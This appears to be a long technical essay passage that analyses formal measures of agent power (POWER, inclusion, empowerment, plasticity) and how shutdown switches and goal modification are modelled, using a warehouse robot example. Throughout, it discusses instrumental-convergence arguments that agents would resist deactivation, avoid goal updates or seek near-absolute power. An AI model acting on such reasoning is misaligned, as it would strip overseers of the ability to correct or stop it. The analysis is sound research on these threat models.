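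Tarsney thinks that the gaps matter less for agents that could gain near-absolute power. Positions are incomparable when each offers something the other lacks. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so inclusion ranks it above every lesser position. Since expected utility varies continuously with the set of lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and most agents would want it unless their prospects were already very good or pursuing it had very serious downsides. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is dangerous.

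Absolute power is always relative to the model's list of outcomes. An agent at the hub that controls its own switch has absolute power over the three outcomes in the example, and perhaps none over anything else. Tarsney gives the example of friends so deferential that they would all accept any pizza toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power must at least partly reduce another's. He leaves open when this makes disempowering others a convergent instrumental goal.

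## Measuring influence in bits: empowerment and plasticity

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later observes. It doesn't depend on goals, whereas POWER requires a distribution over them and Tarsney judges his relations by what agents with random goals would choose. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced empowerment as a general motive for an organism or robot that has no particular task. They noticed that board game players, chimpanzees and people with savings all benefit from keeping their options open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open at the moment.

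### Information and channel capacity

The definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits, because heads is usually the right guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

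I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone learns X. Suppose a sender presses one of two keys, each key lights its own lamp, and a receiver sees the lamps. If the sender presses both keys equally often, the lamps carry 1 bit of information about the keys. If the sender presses the same key nine times out of ten, they carry 0.47 bits, although the wiring is the same. Channel capacity does not depend on the sender's habits, because it is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the keys could produce.

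Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations. For a horizon of n steps, it is

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O)

where O is the agent's observation after the n actions, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. To calculate it, one needs only the probability with which each sequence leads to each observation. Rewards play no part, so nobody has to choose a distribution over goals. The agent's actual behaviour plays no part either. In a later paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. A chess robot and a draughts robot with identical bodies in identical positions therefore have the same empowerment.

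If every action sequence leads to one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

### Scores for the example

At the hub without a switch, the agent can bring about two observations, being at job A and being at job B, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the off state, nothing depends on the agent's actions, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

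| State | Observations the agent can bring about | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub without a switch | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| Job A | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Job B | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Off | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Hub with k jobs and no switch | k | log₂ k bits | k/(k + 1) |

Empowerment and POWER rank these states in the same order but space them differently. A third job adds 0.58 bits of empowerment, and a tenth adds 0.15. Empowerment has no upper limit as jobs are added, whereas POWER always stays below 1.

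The off state's score of zero depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that in a model with a predator, all of an agent's actions should have the same effect once the agent is dead, which makes its empowerment zero. Salge and colleagues go further and equate zero empowerment with death. This is too strong, because an agent at job A also scores zero but is still working.

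A more detailed model can separate the two. Suppose the robot at job A chooses one of four shelves to work on at every step, and its sensors report which one. Job A then scores 2 bits and off still scores 0. Splitting the off outcome into three changed the ranking by permuted inclusion, but it doesn't affect these scores because the agent doesn't influence which of the three occurs.

### Horizon, noise and sensors

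The choice of horizon can reverse a ranking. In the model with four shelves, the hub has a one-step empowerment of 1 bit, less than job A's 2 bits. With a horizon of two steps, a robot that starts at the hub can end up at any of the four shelves or at job B, which gives five possible observations, or 2.32 bits. Job A still has 2 bits. Events beyond the horizon don't affect empowerment, so a robot that will shut down in ten steps has the same five-step empowerment as one that will run forever.

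Noise lowers empowerment. If the robot at the hub ends up at the wrong job one time in ten, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and if this happens half the time, its empowerment is zero. But if it always ends up at the wrong job, its empowerment is 1 bit again, because a robot that knew this could choose the opposite action.

An agent's empowerment depends on its sensors as well as its actions. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid that can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put at each step. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits wherever it starts. They then added a box that the agent can push. Close to the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can vary the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent's sensors don't register the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though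 the agent can still push the box.

Klyubin and colleagues did this deliberately, to count only the influence that an agent can perceive. This is a serious limitation for someone judging how much an AI system could do to the world. A robot that can't tell job A from job B has no empowerment at the hub, even if its choice matters a great deal to the warehouse's owner. An analyst can replace the robot's sensors with a fuller description of the world, but must then decide which differences to include.

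Finer sensors also raise the score. If a robot can stop anywhere along an eight-metre aisle and its sensor measures position to the nearest metre, it can produce about eight different readings, or 3 bits. With a sensor accurate to a centimetre, it can produce about 800, or 9.6 bits. With a perfect sensor and no noise, the score would have no limit, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to keep it finite. A score in bits is therefore hard to interpret unless the horizon and sensor are also reported.

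### Influence over things that don't matter

Empowerment gives equal weight to every difference the agent can observe. The four shelves add 2 bits to job A even if the differences between them matter to no one. Thorstad's Dreamland, where an idle agent can wander among many harmless states, would also score high.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly this can mislead a robot that tries to maximise a person's empowerment. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can offer either of two interfaces:

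- A board of seven lights. At each step, the person can flip one light or leave them all alone, but can't reach any goal. Eight choices at each of three steps produce 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- A working interface. The lights are frozen, but the person can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or not at all. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer the board of lights, even though the person can't use it to achieve anything they want. These scores use a version of empowerment that counts whole histories. If only the final state counts, as in the original definition, the board still scores higher, at 6 bits to 2.3.

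This example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal, so none was trivial. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with the average chance of attaining a goal. The two rankings had an average agreement of 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Empowerment is therefore a rough guide to the ability to achieve goals even when no useless options inflate it.

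Some disagreement is unavoidable, because empowerment ranks every position by a number, and Tarsney's theorem shows that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent. His veto over one of three outcomes has an empowerment of 0.58 bits and his boost has only 0.21 bits, yet agents that are hard to please prefer the boost. A higher score therefore doesn't guarantee that most agents would want the position.

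### Plasticity

Empowerment measures how much an agent influences the world, whereas an overseer's commands are the world's influence on the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proposes a measure called plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. The paper defines an agent as any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions and observations, and an environment as any rule that does the same for the next observation.

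Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which way influence runs. If a robot's movements match the letters on a display panel, the mutual information is the same whether the robot follows the panel or the panel reports what the robot has done. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, uses the order of events:

I(X(1:n) → Y(1:n)) = Σ I(X(1:i); Y(i) | Y(1:i−1)), summed over i from 1 to n

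X(1:i) means the first i signals in the sequence X. Each term is the amount by which those signals reduce uncertainty about the next Y, given all the earlier Ys. If X and Y influence each other, the directed information from X to Y and from Y to X add up to the ordinary mutual information between them, provided one of the two counts only signals from strictly earlier steps. This is called the conservation law.

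Massey's version requires two sequences of equal length that start at the first step. Abel and colleagues want to measure influence over any part of an agent's life, partly because neural networks can lose their ability to learn as training goes on. They therefore define generalised directed information from a window of steps a to b to another window of steps c to d:

I(X(a:b) → Y(c:d)) = Σ I(X(a:k); Y(i) | Y(1:i−1), X(1:a−1)), summed over i from max(a,c) to d, where k is the smaller of i and b

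The extra condition, X(1:a−1), removes the effects of signals sent before the window opened. Without it, an early signal that affected both sequences could make a later one look influential. Plasticity and empowerment then have matching definitions:

Plasticity = max I(O(a:b) → A(c:d)), over a set of environments

Empowerment = max I(A(a:b) → O(c:d)), over a set of agents

If the set contains only one environment or agent, there is nothing to maximise, and the result is the information that actually flows. An agent's plasticity in an environment is positive exactly when its observations in the window help predict at least one of its actions. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions has no plasticity in any environment.

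Agents and environments have the same mathematical form, so their roles can be exchanged. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof is to write out the definitions and swap the names. Abel and colleagues give the example of a poker game in which Alice observes Bob's actions and Bob observes Alice's, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. Likewise, if an overseer were a robot's entire environment, the robot's plasticity would be the overseer's influence over the robot's actions.

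### The tension between them

Abel and colleagues also prove that empowerment and plasticity can't both be at their maximum. For a single agent in a single environment, measured over the same two windows,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(m log₂ |A|, n log₂ |O|)

where m is the number of steps in the action window, n is the number in the observation window, and |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The paper gives the length of a window from a to b as b − a, but a window that includes both ends has b − a + 1 steps. The correction matters for short windows, since the printed bound would be zero for a window of one step.

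The bound follows from the conservation law. The sum on the left equals the mutual information between the two windows, given what came before them, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either window. Plasticity can reach the bound, leaving empowerment at zero, if the environment sends random observations and the agent copies each one as its next action. The paper's proof of this assumes that there are at least as many possible observations as actions, and that the observation window is at least as long as the action window.

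Suppose a panel at the hub displays "A" or "B" depending on a fair coin toss. The robot sees the panel, moves to a job and then observes which job it reached. The windows contain this one action and the two observations. The robot has two possible actions, so the bound is 1 bit.

| What the robot does | Plasticity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the panel | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Follows the panel three times out of four, at random | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
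| Ignores the panel and tosses its own coin | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always goes to job A | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If the robot always follows the panel, anyone who has seen the panel knows which job comes next, so the action adds no information. The less the robot depends on the panel, the more information its action adds. But the last row shows that lower plasticity does not by itself bring higher empowerment, because the theorem only limits the sum of the two, and an agent can be well below that limit.

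The last row also shows that this form of empowerment doesn't measure control in the everyday sense. A robot that prefers job A and always goes there gets its preferred outcome every time, yet scores zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent must randomise to generate directed information, whereas an agent that pursues a goal rationally tends not to randomise.

The theorem concerns information that actually flows, whereas the original definition of empowerment measures a capacity, the maximum over everything the robot could do. By that definition, the robot's empowerment at the hub is 1 bit in all four rows, so being obedient doesn't reduce it. The trade-off applies only when the windows match, so an agent may alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment.

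Abel and colleagues suggest that designers should balance the two, since an agent with too little plasticity can't adapt and one with too little empowerment can't control its environment. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) tested what happens when an agent pursues plasticity alone. In a small environment with two states and two actions, their method produced a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger one, the agent could enter a room where its moves worked as intended or a room where every action sent it to a random cell, and it headed for the random room. Their method maximises a quantity that differs slightly from the directed-information definition, but the result fits that definition, which counts reacting to noise as much as reacting to useful information.

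### Exposure to an overseer

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) describes plasticity as pressure from the environment on the agent, which sounds close to exposure. The two match well when the overseer gives commands that the agent observes and obeys. The robot that always follows the panel has 1 bit of plasticity, and a robot that stops working when it sees a stop signal also fits the definition. Even here, plasticity doesn't isolate the overseer's influence, because it includes the agent's reactions to everything else it observes.

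The score also depends on how unpredictable the commands are. If the overseer is certain to send the robot to job B, the robot's plasticity is zero even though it obeys. Abel and colleagues note that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, because an agent can't respond to different turns of events if only one is possible. Rare commands also add little to the score. A stop signal with a 1% chance of appearing can contribute at most 0.08 bits, while a coin toss that tells the robot whether to paint a box red or blue contributes 1 bit.

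Taking the maximum over a set of environments that covers everything the overseer could do can solve this only if the set includes an environment where the overseer's choice is uncertain. This is because the definition evaluates each environment separately. Suppose the set contains only two environments, one where the panel always shows "A" and one where it always shows "B". Both are deterministic, so the maximum is zero even for a robot that would obey either command.

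Cutting the power is harder to represent. If someone pulls out the cable without warning, the robot stops, but not because of anything it observed. Abel and colleagues define an agent as a rule for responding to histories, and their framework has no separate way to represent that the rule has stopped running. A modeller could let the robot's actions have no effect after the cut, which would reduce its empowerment without recording any influence on its actions. Or the modeller could add an observation called "no power" and require the agent to respond with an action called "nothing". The cut would then contribute to plasticity, even for a robot that ignored all real commands, because the model treats the cut as a command that the robot follows.

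Rewriting a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, raises a similar problem, because plasticity is defined for one fixed rule and the agent follows a different rule after the change. Abel and colleagues consider variants that measure the influence of observations on an agent's memory, parameters or policy instead of its actions. In a blog post, Abel (2025) calls this a cognitive view of adaptation, in contrast to a behavioural one. Such a variant would capture a robot's learning from what it sees, but not an engineer's direct changes to the weights, unless those changes were related to the robot's observations.

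To capture that case, one could measure the directed information from the overseer's interventions to the agent's weights. This would track exposure more closely, but it would no longer be plasticity as the paper defines it, and it would measure how far others can change the agent rather than what the agent can change. One could also move the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is only the program that reads the weights, and the weights belong to its environment, then the agent observes the new weights when an engineer overwrites the old ones, and the change counts towards its plasticity. The same change does not count when the weights are part of the agent.

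## Writing shutdown into the model

POWER, inclusion and empowerment all take a finished model as input, so whoever builds the model has to include the possibility of shutdown. They must decide who controls the off switch and how many different states count as off, and the scores depend heavily on these choices.

### Who holds the switch

Tarsney's decision trees contain only the agent's choices and chance events, so an overseer's decision has to appear as a chance event. Its probability can depend on the agent's earlier choices. In an MDP, the overseer's decision is likewise part of the transition probabilities.

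In the running example, the hub can have any of these arrangements:

- There is no switch.
- The agent has its own switch, so going to off is a third action.
- A switch fires with probability q whatever the agent does. This could be a power cut, or an overseer who draws lots.
- An overseer holds the switch, but the agent can reliably provoke or avoid a shutdown. For example, the overseer always switches the robot off if it blocks the fire exit, and never does so otherwise.

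The table uses independent uniform rewards for POWER and a horizon of one step for empowerment.

| Switch at the hub | POWER | Empowerment | Inclusion, compared with no switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1 bit | – |
| The agent's own | 3/4 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | Higher |
| Fires with probability q | 2/3 − q/6 (0.617 at q = 0.3) | 1 − q bits (0.7 at q = 0.3) | No ranking |
| An overseer's, which the agent can provoke or avoid | 3/4 | 1.58 bits | Higher |

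An agent that controls its own off switch can settle in the best of three states (the two jobs and off), for an average reward of 3/4, the mean of the largest of three uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. If the switch instead fires by chance, with probability q, the agent's best option is to head for the better job. It gets there with probability 1 − q, for an average reward of 2/3, and otherwise ends up in off, for an average of 1/2. Its POWER is therefore (1 − q) · 2/3 + q · 1/2 = 2/3 − q/6.

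Empowerment measures how much information the agent's next observation can carry about its action. If the agent arrives at a job, the observation identifies which of two actions it took, which is 1 bit. If it goes to off, the observation carries no information about the action. The agent arrives at a job with probability 1 − q, so the capacity is 1 − q bits.

The overseer who responds to the blocked fire exit gives the agent the same scores as a switch the agent controls itself, because the transition probabilities are the same. Each of the three states follows with certainty from one of the agent's actions. A robot that wants to save electricity can block the exit, and a robot that wants to work can keep it clear. The model does not represent the fact that the overseer still makes the decision and could change the policy.

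Real overseers are usually less predictable. Suppose this one always switches the robot off if it blocks the exit, and switches it off with probability q if it doesn't. A robot that likes off best will block the exit. Any other robot will head for the better job and, with probability q, get off's reward instead of the job's. The difference between those rewards, counted as zero when the robot likes off best, averages 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. The robot would have POWER 3/4 with its own switch, so here it has 3/4 − q/4. At q = 0.3 this is 0.675, slightly more than the 2/3 it would have with no switch, even though a robot heading for a job faces a 30% risk of an unwanted shutdown.

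POWER is higher with this arrangement than with no switch whenever q is below 1/3, but empowerment is higher only when q is below about 0.23. The capacity in this case is log₂(1 + 2ᶜ) bits, where c = 1 − H(q)/(1 − q) and H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. At q = 0.3 this gives 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit without a switch.

### A switch that inclusion cannot rank

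If the agent controls the switch, it can obtain every lottery it could obtain without one, and others, so its position ranks higher by inclusion. With a chance switch, all the agent's lotteries change. Without a switch, they form the edge of the triangle between job A and job B. With the switch, every lottery assigns probability q to "off", so they form a shorter line parallel to that edge. The two lines share no points, so neither position ranks above the other.

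Relabelling the outcomes doesn't help. The agent can make one outcome certain without a switch, but not with a chance switch. With a chance switch, it can obtain a lottery in which all three outcomes are possible, and no relabelling puts that lottery on an edge of the triangle. So permuted inclusion ranks the hub without a switch above certain shutdown, but not above a 30% risk of shutdown.

Yet most random agents prefer to have no switch. Without one, the agent gets the better job. With a chance switch, it is turned off with probability q and otherwise gets the better job, so it prefers no switch unless off is its favourite outcome. If no two outcomes have the same utility, two thirds of random agents prefer no switch, whether q is one in a million or 99%. POWER also measures the size of the loss, which is q/6 on average.

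The average hides the switch's opposite effects on the two goals from the start of the example. An agent whose goal favours job A earns a reward of 1 per step without a switch, and 0.7 with a switch that has a 30% chance of turning it off. An agent whose goal is to save electricity earns 0.4 without the switch and 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55 with it. The second agent gains from a risk it can't control because its best available job is worse than being off.

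Both agents would rather control the switch themselves than leave it to chance. The agent's own switch ranks above the chance switch by inclusion, and any agent with no ties in its utilities strictly prefers it. The difference in POWER is 1/12 + q/6, or 0.133 at q = 0.3.

### Outside events mistaken for choices

A diagram of the hub with a switch has arrows to job A, job B and off, and all three are easy to misread as actions. If the switch has a 30% chance of turning the robot off, an analyst who makes this mistake will calculate a POWER of 0.75 instead of 0.617, and empowerment of 1.58 bits instead of 0.7. The analyst will also report that installing the switch raises the robot's POWER by 0.083, when the switch actually lowers it by 0.05.

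*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) calls a mistake of this kind the schedule trap. In its toy system, an outside schedule, represented by one bit, determines the next state, and the agent's actions have no effect. In the correct model, every action leads to the same distribution of results, so the agent's empowerment is zero. If the modeller treats the schedule as the agent's action, the agent appears to have one bit of control.

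The same mistake could occur in the warehouse without a switch. Suppose a timetable that the robot can't alter sends it to job A on some days and job B on others. The robot's empowerment is zero and its POWER is 1/2. An analyst who mistakes the timetable for the robot's choice will calculate 1 bit and 2/3, the values for a robot that is free to choose.

The opposite mistake is to treat something the agent can influence as fixed. An engineer might record that the overseer shuts down 30% of robots and write q = 0.3 into the model, without noticing that the overseer never shuts down robots that keep the fire exit clear. The model will then give 0.617 where the correct score is 0.75. If q is the same for every action, the best action for each goal is also the same as it would be with no switch, so the model can't represent an agent that tries to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues predict that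 agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", but a model with a fixed q assumes that this is impossible.

### How many states count as off

Thorstad's Dreamland concerns the other decision. It replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states that the agent can't leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. Three dream states are enough to copy everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms, because an agent that can move freely among them can imitate any route through a room's entrance and two inner states. The theorem about keeping options open therefore applies at every discount rate.

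In the running example, suppose ten dream states replace the off state. An agent in any of them can choose the best of the ten and stay there, so its POWER is 10/11, or 0.91. This is far above the 1/2 for a single off state and also higher than the 2/3 for a robot at the hub that can do either job. If the agent can step from the hub into any dream state, the best of the twelve places where it could settle is in Dreamland with probability 10/12. With a single off state, off was the best place with probability 1/3.

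Thorstad presents the result as a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorems to argue that agents will resist shutdown. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger isn't "durable" (his term for hard to fix), because designers could remove it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value the dream states about equally, then they can no longer use the fact that shutdown is a single state to show that agents will avoid it.

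The first option seems more like a sign that something is wrong with the count than a practical remedy. A robot whose goal is to put boxes on shelves has no use for ten ways of counting sheep, so telling it about them would not change its decision. The second option is more plausible.

This is a bigger problem for the theorems than for POWER. An analyst who thinks that agents will value the dream states similarly can build that assumption into the distribution over goals. Suppose each dream state's reward is the sum of a part they all share, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.9, and an individual part, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The POWER of a dream state is then 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/11 = 0.54, close to the 0.5 of a single off state. But the theorems compare this distribution with all its rearrangements. The example now has 13 states, so there are 286 ways to choose which ten share a common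 part. Only one of these groups the ten dream states together, and it counts no more than any other.

The same reasoning applies to the states in which the agent is running. If an analyst may treat ten dream states as nearly equivalent, a critic may do the same with the thousands of ways Pac-Man could stay alive. The argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown then needs a further premise, that an agent's likely goals distinguish more among the things it could do while running than among the things that could happen once it is off. This is plausible for a warehouse robot, whose goals probably concern boxes, but counting states cannot establish it because it is a claim about goals.

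Splitting off into ten states does not always raise its score. It matters whether the agent can choose among them, and when:

| What determines which of the ten states the agent is in | POWER once off | Empowerment once off | POWER at the hub with the agent's own switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, which can keep moving among them | 10/11 | 3.32 bits | 12/13 |
| The agent, but only when it switches itself off | 1/2 | 0 bits | 12/13 |
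| Chance, with equal probabilities | 1/2 | 0 bits | 0.71 |

The middle row could describe a robot that chooses one of ten parking places before it switches off. This gives it more options at the hub, but none once it is off. In the last row, the hub scores less than the 3/4 it had with a single off state. This is because an average of ten independent rewards is rarely very high, so switching off is less often the best choice.

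### Does the agent's design settle the number?

Turner has argued that modelers are not free to choose the number of states. His blog post *MDPs are not subjective* answers a critic who imagined a student recording every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model's states include the blog's text, no two histories lead to the same state, and the diagram becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. With independent rewards, every state then has the same POWER, so this seemingly trivial detail removes all the differences the measure was meant to detect.

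Turner replies that he used to accept this criticism but now thinks it is wrong. A real agent receives observations and produces actions in particular formats. If its next observation depends only on its current observation and latest action, those formats and the workings of the environment completely determine the MDP. The claim that Pac-Man's "game over" state is really five googolplex states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) is a claim about the format of the observations, and anyone can check that it is false. Turner adds that if it were true, optimal policies really would tend to "die" immediately.

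Turner published the same argument on a discussion forum as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, where a reader objected that it only moves the subjective decision to the choice of formats. A designer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death, and living happily ever after. Staying alive would then offer no more options than dying. The reader expected a trade-off between simplicity and performance to rule out such extreme designs, and thought the reasonable designs would mostly agree about power. Turner answered that the format doesn't have to be unique. To predict an agent's behavior, one considers the formats its builders might use, assigns a distribution over goals to each, and applies the theorems. He found it plausible that the choice of format would make little practical difference, but did not claim to have shown it.

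This is a good answer to an analyst who relabels an existing agent's off state to get a different score, but Thorstad describes a different environment, which a designer could build. Under Turner's rule, the ten dream states count if the agent's observations distinguish them, and he accepts that consequence in his remark about the five googolplex states. He therefore ends up with the first option in the dilemma. To avoid it, he would have to say that the agent's likely goals treat the dream states alike. The format of the observations can't show this, because an agent may be able to tell ten states apart without caring which one it is in.

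The rule also gives little guidance about real shutdowns. Pac-Man's program keeps running after the player dies and displays a final screen, which counts as an observation. Each possible final arrangement of the maze gives a different screen, so there are many "game over" states. This doesn't undermine the argument for staying alive, because a player who wants to finish on a particular screen usually has to survive long enough to reach it. But a robot without power receives no observations and chooses no actions. If the modeller counts only what the robot can observe, there is at most one off state, however much the warehouse changes afterwards. If the robot's goals concern the warehouse, the model needs a state for each way those changes could matter to those goals.

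A participant in the forum discussion raised the related problem of what the transition probabilities should be when the computer running the agent is down. Turner agreed that this complicates things, though he was fairly confident that POWER would adapt to an appropriate model. To avoid the problem, they considered a chatbot whose text simply appears in the world at every step, whatever happens to its computer. If the state records all the chatbot's past messages, and the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer closes the browser window, its POWER never changes. Turner saw nothing wrong with this result, since nothing in the model can reduce the chatbot's ability to produce text. But this model doesn't include shutdown, so it can't be used to measure how much power a chatbot would lose by being switched off.

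### Checks for both errors

A simple way to test a model of a chance switch is to set q to 0 and then to 1. At q = 0, the switch never fires, so the hub should score 2/3 and 1 bit, as it does without a switch. At q = 1, the hub should score 1/2 and 0 bits, like the off state. The correct formulas give these values. A model that wrongly lists "off" among the agent's actions gives 3/4 and 1.58 bits even when the switch never fires.

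Tsiokos also suggests checking the model by removing every action but one. An agent with a single action has no control, so its empowerment must be zero, however much its surroundings change. He confirmed this for horizons of one, two and three steps in a system that kept moving by itself. Under independent uniform rewards, POWER should fall to 1/2. If a score stays above these values after the modeller has removed all but one of the real agent's commands, the modeller has treated some outside event as a choice.

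One can find the opposite error by listing the probability of shutdown for each action. If the probabilities are equal, the agent has no influence over the switch at that step. If they differ, a single value of q is wrong. The difference may not appear in logs of past shutdowns if the agent has never tried the relevant action, so an engineer may need to test what happens when the robot blocks the exit.

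The most useful test of the off state is to calculate empowerment after shutdown, using an observation detailed enough to distinguish all the states in the model. Empowerment is zero in a true shutdown but 3.32 bits in Dreamland with ten states, which shows that the agent there is still making choices.

The modeller should describe the running agent and the stopped agent in the same detail. In the simplest model, job A and the off state each have a POWER of 1/2. If the model distinguishes four shelves at job A and the robot can move freely among them, job A's POWER rises to 4/5. The modeller should then split the off state into four as well, one for each shelf where the robot might stop. Each of these still has a POWER of 1/2, because a stopped robot can't move to another shelf.

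## Writing modification into the model

A modified agent continues to choose actions, unlike one that has been shut down, so the model has to specify what the agent can do after the change and what it will try to do. Each kind of modification changes a different part of an MDP.

- **Changed abilities** alter the transition probabilities. If an engineer might remove the robot's arm, the model needs one version of the hub with the arm and another without it, and only the version with the arm leads to job B.
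- **Overridden actions** leave the agent's goal and abilities alone, but the action that takes effect isn't always the one the agent chose. The model needs a rule that connects the agent's policy to the actions actually carried out.
- **Changed goals** alter the reward function, which an ordinary MDP keeps fixed. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, solves this by making the goal part of the state. An update then moves the agent from one state to another that differs only in the goal.

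### Whose goals score the altered agent

An analyst who includes the goal in the state can work out how the agent will behave after an update, but still needs a way to score the result. POWER and Tarsney's relations both assume that the agent keeps its goal, so neither specifies whose goals count after an update.

The original-goal reading scores the altered agent by how well it serves the goals it had before the change, and the successor reading by what it can achieve for the goals it has afterwards.

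Suppose the overseer replaces the robot's goal at the hub, before it moves, with a new goal drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The robot then goes to whichever job the new goal rates higher. Because the two goals are independent, the old goal's reward for that job is still uniform between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2. The reward under the new goal averages 2/3, because the robot chose the better of two jobs by that goal.

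| Change at the hub | Original-goal reading | Successor reading | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Goal replaced by an independent one | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Goal reversed | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Job B removed, goal kept | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Third job added, goal kept | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| Third job added, goal replaced by an independent one | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |

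Giving the robot a random new goal lowers its score to 1/2 under the original-goal reading, the same as shutdown, but doesn't lower it under the successor reading. Replacing the goal doesn't change empowerment, because empowerment doesn't depend on goals.

Modification matches shutdown only on average. Measured by the goal that gives 1 to job A, 0.4 to job B and 0 to off, the expected reward per step is 0.7 after the agent gets a random new goal and 0 after shutdown. Measured by the goal of saving electricity, it is 0.3 after the agent gets a new goal and 0.9 after shutdown.

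A modification can also be worse than shutdown. If the overseer reverses the robot's goal, the robot seeks what it used to avoid and goes to the job that is worse by its old standards. That job is worth 1/3 on average, the mean of the smaller of two uniform random numbers. Ordinary POWER can't fall this low, because it assumes that the agent pursues the same goal the analyst uses to score it. Omohundro's book-loving agent that becomes a book-burner is an example of such a reversal.

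If the analyst keeps to the original goal, the successor's choice works like a chance event, and replacement shrinks the robot's set of lotteries to one, an even chance of each job. The unmodified robot could obtain that lottery by tossing a coin, and it could obtain many others too. Inclusion therefore ranks keeping the goal above replacing it, although it couldn't rank the switchless hub above being off. On the successor reading, the robot has the same set of lotteries whether or not its goal is replaced.

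The readings differ most over upgrades. An upgrade that adds a third job raises the score from 2/3 to 3/4 if the robot keeps its goal. If the upgrade also replaces the goal, the successor reading still gives 3/4, but the original-goal reading gives 1/2, because a more capable robot with unrelated goals serves the old goal no better than a less capable one. If the goal survives the upgrade with probability p, the original-goal score is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/2, which is higher than the no-upgrade score of 2/3 only if p is above 2/3.

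Some agents would accept the upgrade even if it were certain to replace their goals. A robot that values the third job at 1, job A at 0.2 and job B at 0.1 can get at most 0.2 without the upgrade. With it, the successor is equally likely to choose any of the three, for an average of 0.43. In general, the upgrade is worthwhile if the third job's value exceeds the better old job's by more than the difference between the two old jobs, which is true for one in six random goals.

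The right reading depends on the question. Someone who wants to predict whether a robot will resist an update needs the original-goal reading, at least if the robot judges its future by its present goal. A warehouse owner who wants to know how much the updated robot could do needs the successor reading, because a score of 1/2 would be misleading for a robot that can now do three jobs. Reports of a power score for a modifiable agent should therefore state which reading they use.

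### Would a random agent keep its goals?

Gallow studies the same problem through an agent's choices. He evaluates a change of desires by the desires the agent has before the change, which is the original-goal reading. An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, but he finds three biases when it chooses among several acts or over several stages.

The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires in grand-world decisions, where every act has its own distinct outcomes. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. An act with several possible outcomes is less often best, because its expected utility averages over those outcomes and so is rarely very high.

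The agent also tends to choose actions that leave it more options later. Suppose that each day it can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. Today's prize has an even chance of being worth more than a given later prize, but it is worth taking only if it is worth more than all of them. With ten prizes whose values follow the same distribution, that happens one time in ten.

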